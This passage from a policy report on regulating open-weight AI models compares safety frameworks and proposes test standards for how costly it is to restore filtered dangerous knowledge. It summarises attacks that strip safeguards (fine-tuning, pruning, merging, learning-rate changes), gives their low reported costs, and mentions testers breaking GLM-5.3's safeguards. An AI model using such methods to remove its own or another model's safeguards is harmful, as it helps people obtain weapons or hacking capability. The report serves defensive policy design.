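"Reliably" sets a high bar. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 20% would add 150 successes for every 1,000 attempts, but a 20% success rate would not count as reliable. "Tools" could also include other companies' open-weight models, in which case each new release, including Amazon's own Ergo, would raise Amazon's baseline. The threshold includes no instruction on whether testers should fine-tune the model first.

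xAI, which released the weights of Grok 2.5 in 2025, set a numerical limit in its framework that year. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is clear and easy to check, but like the Chinese requirement it measures refusals, and so applies only until somebody removes them.

The table sets out what each document requires. "Not stated" marks a gap in the provisions described above.

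| Document | Criterion | Assumed attacker | Required test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer's own risk levels | Realistic misuser, no budget stated | Up-to-date tests; safeguards must withstand fine-tuning | Fines or withdrawal |
| California and New York laws | Developer's own thresholds | Not stated | Developer's own, with published results | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules or its own framework |
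| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Not stated | Independent verification, largest developers only | Up to $1 million a day for breaking reporting rules |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government standards, not yet written | Not stated | Government testing | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Not stated | Independent testing | No release without approval |
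| Chinese technical requirements | At least 95% refusals | Not stated | Set of questions | Applies to public services, not downloads |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help beyond 2021 tools | Novice, no budget stated | Non-refusing version, fine-tuned if weights will be public | High models need sufficient safeguards |
| Meta | Uniquely enables catastrophe, or gives significant uplift | Attacker with current tools | Tests suited to the planned release | Halt development, or keep in-house |
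| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Low to medium resources | Not stated for open weights | Approved safety case before release |
| Amazon | Material uplift beyond public tools | Non-expert | Not stated for open weights | No release without suitable safeguards |
| xAI | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted requests | Not stated | Set of requests | Not stated for open weights |

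## How an access-difficulty standard could be written

A rule requiring dangerous knowledge to be hard to recover has to specify what attacker to assume, how to measure how hard recovery is, how to run the test, and how much to allow for better attacks. Existing laws and policies don't specify these, and the choices can determine whether a model passes.

### Which attacker to assume

Zhang compared the safety policies of 12 developers and found that several, including those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, do not describe the attacker. Others use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a small company, gives one of the most specific descriptions in its policy on hacking, which considers an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to be specific, but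 Zhang notes that two of the major ones, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of the kind.

Computer security already has a scale that a regulator could borrow. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a guide to stopping thieves from stealing a company's weights. It sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the definitions:

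| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
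| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's budgets and time limits for attackers apply fairly well to recovery attacks, but its skill descriptions do not. RAND was considering people who break into a guarded company, and it excluded published models because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. Its definitions mostly describe expertise in hacking and espionage, whereas a recovery attack requires expertise in machine learning and perhaps biology. Insiders rank at OC3 because they can reach company systems, which is no advantage once the weights are public.

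RAND also ranks attackers on a single scale, where those at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. A biology start-up might rank only at OC1 for hacking but have laboratory records that a spy agency lacks. Zhang's six attributes capture such differences, but they make the rule more complicated.

A regulator could adapt the scale to recovery attacks much as RAND, in a later report, adapted it from the theft of weights to the theft of research ideas. RAND's researchers kept the five levels, asked experts again which attacks an attacker at each level could carry out, and added six new kinds of attack. For recovery attacks, the experts could be machine-learning engineers and biologists.

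The adapted scale would also have to account for repeated attempts. RAND's ratings estimate the chance that one operation succeeds. A failed theft may alert the company, but someone with downloaded weights can fail in private as often as he likes. RAND also warns that a state pays much less for each additional attack than for its first, because it reuses its tools. Once someone has altered published weights, the next user may pay only to download and run the altered copy.

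On money alone, every recovery priced so far fits within the budget of OC1, the weakest attacker on the scale. The attack on filtered language models cost $50, the attack on protein models cost $79, and the recovery with Evo 2 cost $760 and took a weekend. Under a rule that assumed even this attacker, those safeguards would count for little. OC3 is a more sensible choice for knowledge that could cause mass casualties. Its $1 million budget is close to what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and a single group at that level can publish its result for attackers at lower levels to use.

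### Which unit to use

Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort among the competing measures of an attack, and say the lack of a common measure makes results hard to compare. Training steps are the least suitable for a legal rule because they vary in size and leave out work done before training starts, such as rewriting the weights. Rosati and colleagues say a guarantee about how much computing an attack requires must specify that work separately.

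Arithmetic operations are more stable, since they don't depend on the size of a step or the price of chips. Dollars are easier to compare with an attacker's budget, but only if the tester gives the date and the prices used. Neither includes people's time. A fuller account of the cost is:

K = p · F + w · L + d

Here F is the number of operations, p the price of each, L the hours of skilled work, w the hourly wage and d the cost of the data. The Evo 2 weekend cost $760 for chips and the coding agent. If the engineer worked for 20 hours at $100 an hour (both figures invented), the total would be $2,760, most of it wages. A volunteer would charge nothing but would still need the skill, so a test report should list the hours separately, along with how much of the work an agent did.

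Whether a model passes can depend entirely on how the tester counts the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about $50 of computing, but thought that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the standard required an attack to cost at least $10,000, this one would show that the model fails only if the tester treated the data as free. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether data is a meaningful barrier at all.

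A cautious standard would assume that an attacker already has any public data. It could give a developer credit for data that an attacker would have to produce in a laboratory or obtain from a restricted archive, but that credit would last only until somebody published the data. It therefore makes sense to set the minimum difficulty for an attacker who already has the data, and to count any difficulty in getting the data as extra protection.

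### How to run the test

People who didn't build a safeguard are better placed to attack it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, recommends keeping the attacking team separate from the defenders so that the two teams don't share blind spots. It also recommends giving the attackers extra advantages, because a real attacker may try much harder than a test team can.

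The paper is mainly about closed models, but both ideas suit open ones. The most useful advantages would be a full description of the safeguard and the text that the filter removed. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss on the documents its filter removed, and a standard could require developers to do so.

How long the test lasts should depend on the assumed attacker. OC3 means ten professionals working for several months, and a two-week exercise can't represent that unless the testers have other advantages. Zhang says that whether a model should get five tries at each problem or 100 also depends on the time and money the attacker can sustain.

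Testers also need freedom to devise their own attacks. Most research concerns fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that safeguards can also weaken when someone deletes some of a model's weights, stores the weights less precisely or merges two models. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover this whole range, but trying every combination would cost too much. One solution is to start with a fixed set of attacks, so that regulators can compare models, and then let testers try anything within the budget. Developers would find it harder to prepare for this second part than for the fixed set.

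#### What counts as recovery

Researchers tend to stop an attack at parity, the point where the attacked model matches an unprotected version of the same model. For a model whose training data was filtered, making the unprotected version requires a second full training run, and no developer is likely to train a trillion-parameter model twice just for a test. Parity can also be a misleading sign of danger. Reaching it does little harm if the unprotected version has little dangerous knowledge, but if that version is very capable, the attacked model may become dangerous long before it catches up.

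A fixed level avoids both problems. The tester could count the knowledge as recovered once the model reaches a set score on private questions and practical tasks, such as the score at which a company would put a closed model under its strictest safeguards. Somebody has to choose and defend that score, and OpenAI has so far done this only in private.

Results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or method of release. Under that rule, Mistral would have had to repeat some tests after the three weeks of extra training it gave Mistral Large 4 before publishing the weights.

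### How much to allow for better attacks

Nobody can recall published weights, so the recovery cost has to stay high for as long as the knowledge is dangerous. If the cost falls at a steady rate, then:

cost after t years = initial cost × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the halving time, the number of years the cost takes to fall by half. If recovery costs $1 million today and h is one year, the cost will halve five times in five years, to about $31,000.

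The halving time matters more than the starting figure. According to the estimates quoted earlier, costs fall 1.4-fold a year if only chips improve and 4.2-fold if training methods improve as well. These rates correspond to halving times of about 2.1 years and 0.48 years. For a recovery that costs $1 million today, they give:

| Halving time | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
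| 2.1 years | $364,000 | $186,000 | $35,000 |
| 1 year | $125,000 | $31,000 | $980 |
| 0.48 years | $13,500 | $770 | under $1 |

A regulator can turn the formula round to find the cost that a model must show at release:

required cost today = lowest acceptable cost × 2^(T/h)

T, the number of years the protection has to last, differs by subject. Knowledge of a particular software flaw loses most of its value once people install the fix, although general hacking skill stays useful. Biology changes more slowly. In a 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take several years even in the best case. A T of ten years is not excessive for such knowledge. If h is one year, the cost of recovery must be about $10 million today to stay above $10,000 for ten years.

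#### Sudden drops

A smooth curve does not capture the discovery of a new attack, which can cut the cost overnight. If discoveries since release have made recovery k times cheaper, the formula becomes:

cost after t years = initial cost × 2^(−t/h) ÷ k

Nobody can predict k, but past experiments give some idea of its size. In one experiment on a filtered biology model, tripling the step size made relearning at least four times faster. Any attacker could have tried this in an afternoon. A fourfold speedup equals two years of steady decline with h at one year. In a test on a very small language model, rewriting the weights before the attack made relearning about eleven times faster.

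Any measured cost is only an upper bound, so a safety factor of at least ten seems reasonable. Applying it to the last example raises the required cost from about $10 million to about $100 million. No safeguard could meet that requirement for a model like Evo 2, which cost an estimated $10 million to train, because an attacker could build a replacement for less than $100 million.

Retesting a model each year after release would show how quickly its protection was failing, though the model could not be recalled. Regulators could use that rate to set h for later releases, and a sharp drop in protection would give DNA suppliers, hospitals and software companies reason to strengthen their own defences.

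### A fixed minimum

The simplest rule lets a developer publish a model's weights only if recovering the dangerous knowledge would cost at least a stated amount. Everyone knows the requirement in advance, and it does not loosen when a competitor releases a model recklessly.

A single figure, however, has to cover very different dangers. It would block the release of a weak model that can't help anyone build a weapon, just because its safeguards are easy to remove. It would also set the same threshold for hacking skill that is useful for a year and knowledge of viruses that is dangerous for decades.

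Another complaint is that such a rule would single out open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with only ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. This is a good reason to test any closed model that customers can fine-tune, but a weaker one for exempting open models, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect its customers' training data and shut the service down.

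### A margin over existing models

A comparative rule would let a developer publish a model that makes dangerous help no cheaper to obtain than it already is. An attacker who can choose among n equally helpful models pays only the lowest recovery cost among them:

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, C_n)

Suppose three such models are available, with recovery costs of $50, $10,000 and $1 million. An attacker would choose the cheapest and pay $50. Releasing a fourth model with a recovery cost of $100 would not lower that price, so withholding it would not stop anyone who could obtain and use the $50 model.

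The weakness is that one careless release sets the standard for everybody. Once a capable model is available with no real safeguard, C falls almost to zero and other developers no longer have a reason to build better safeguards. Small increases in capability also add up from one release to the next. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether this cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be. Such reviews help only if they can tighten the rule, and a developer reviewing its own releases has little incentive to tighten it.

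### A rule graduated by severity

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that neither a blanket ban nor unrestricted release suits every model. They want conditions to tighten as models become more capable, with some future weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary*, a longer report by the same three people, would base openness on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure.

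Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A green model may be released in full if the risk stays acceptable even in altered copies. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release. A red model stays private until it passes a new assessment.

The details could combine the choices above. This example uses a halving time of one year and a tenfold safety margin, and its categories are invented:

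| Worst plausible harm | Attacker to withstand | Protection must last | Recovery cost required at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fraud | Not specified | – | No minimum |
| Serious hacking | OC2, $10,000 | 2 years | $400,000 |
| Mass casualties | OC3, $1 million | 10 years | about $10 billion |

The last figure is absurdly high, which shows that no plausible recovery cost is enough when the harm is severe and lasting. A developer would instead have to show that the model adds little danger even after a successful attack. For hacking, the $400,000 requirement is imaginable, although it is thousands of times the price of any recovery from a filtered language model so far.

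The boundaries in a graduated rule are difficult to place, and some choices would weaken the rule over time. Tse and colleagues would give the heaviest scrutiny to open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks to open models well below that level. Because closed models keep improving, a model well below the frontier in 2028 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026, yet it would get only light checks. Boundaries based on what a model can do would not shift as closed models improve.

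Tse and colleagues also let the threshold depend on how well a society could withstand the harm. That makes sense for a service offered in one country, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest hospitals and computer security, so the threshold would have to be set for the least prepared country.

### Staged release through monitored access

A developer can open a model gradually and watch what happens before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab lists these possible stages: monitored access through the company's service, fine-tuning on its servers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

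Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most informative stage for measuring recovery. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a step towards open release would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Customers then have little reason to disguise harmful data. The developer could learn how much training people need to restore dangerous knowledge, and could still close their accounts.

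The more technical stages are less practical. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may still be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It can also release the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of the largest open-weight models.

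Staging mainly benefits defenders. An open letter from the technology industry, hosted by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Staging can give them a head start, but only if the developer thinks to invite them.

Monitoring during a staged release can miss the most dangerous users, who know that the company is watching and have every reason to wait until the weights are public. Staging also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. GLM-5.3 went through every stage, yet outside testers soon got past its safeguards with simple techniques and found that it could build complete attacks on software. A slower release would not have prevented this unless one stage had included a test that the model could fail.

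### A safe harbour for developers who test

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't face certain penalties if it meets set conditions. It could reward developers who test as well as punish those who don't.

The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models by Chinese companies. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving antitrust protection only to laboratories that also release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

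Its reasons are mainly economic. Software developers build on Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and hard to plan around, and the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models. A release schedule would fix that, and the evaluation would come before each release.

A release schedule also puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model, because if it fails, the public loses a promised release and the company may lose its legal protection. Exchanging legal protection for scheduled releases improves safety only if the law lets the company miss a date without penalty when a model fails.

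A more modest version would limit a developer's liability for what strangers do with its weights if it had run a prescribed set of recovery attacks and published the results. That would make open release easier to insure, but developers might prepare only for those attacks. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tests encourages superficial safeguards, and a fixed list tied to legal protection could do the same. The protection should therefore also require an open-ended attack by outsiders, and should apply only to releases made while the list is current.

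### Who falls outside

Any national standard would miss most of the strongest open-weight models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) lists four Chinese models among the most capable: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Anthropic supports mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but concedes the testing would have to be global to work. The company thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

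American open models may also escape review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that the federal government's voluntary safety review exempted US companies' open-weight models. Tech Policy Press objects that publishing weights is a separate business decision, and that a company should have to reduce foreseeable risks either way.

Small laboratories may be unable to afford a test designed for large companies. A test attack with a $1 million budget might cost more than training the model did. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics complain that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Slater (2026) writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume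 a single company controls a product and everything that happens to it later, which is not how open-source projects work. In California, open-source developers pointed out such mismatches and secured changes to several bills.

Anthropic would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. An exemption based on capability is safer than one based on a company's size or revenue, because a small team can fine-tune a large model for very little money. A cheap first test could identify the models that score well on dangerous subjects, and only those would undergo the full attack. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government set criteria for which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.

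Tse and colleagues' framework and the European rules both cover only general-purpose AI. Their most worrying omission is specialised biological models. DNA and protein models provide the clearest examples of researchers restoring filtered abilities for less than $1,000.

A standard for these models would need its own definition of recovery, because they don't answer exam questions. Testers could compare the models' predictions with laboratory measurements separately for each virus family, since filtering can have almost no effect on one family even when it lowers average accuracy. The standard would also have to cover small models, which any threshold based on the size of the training run would probably miss.
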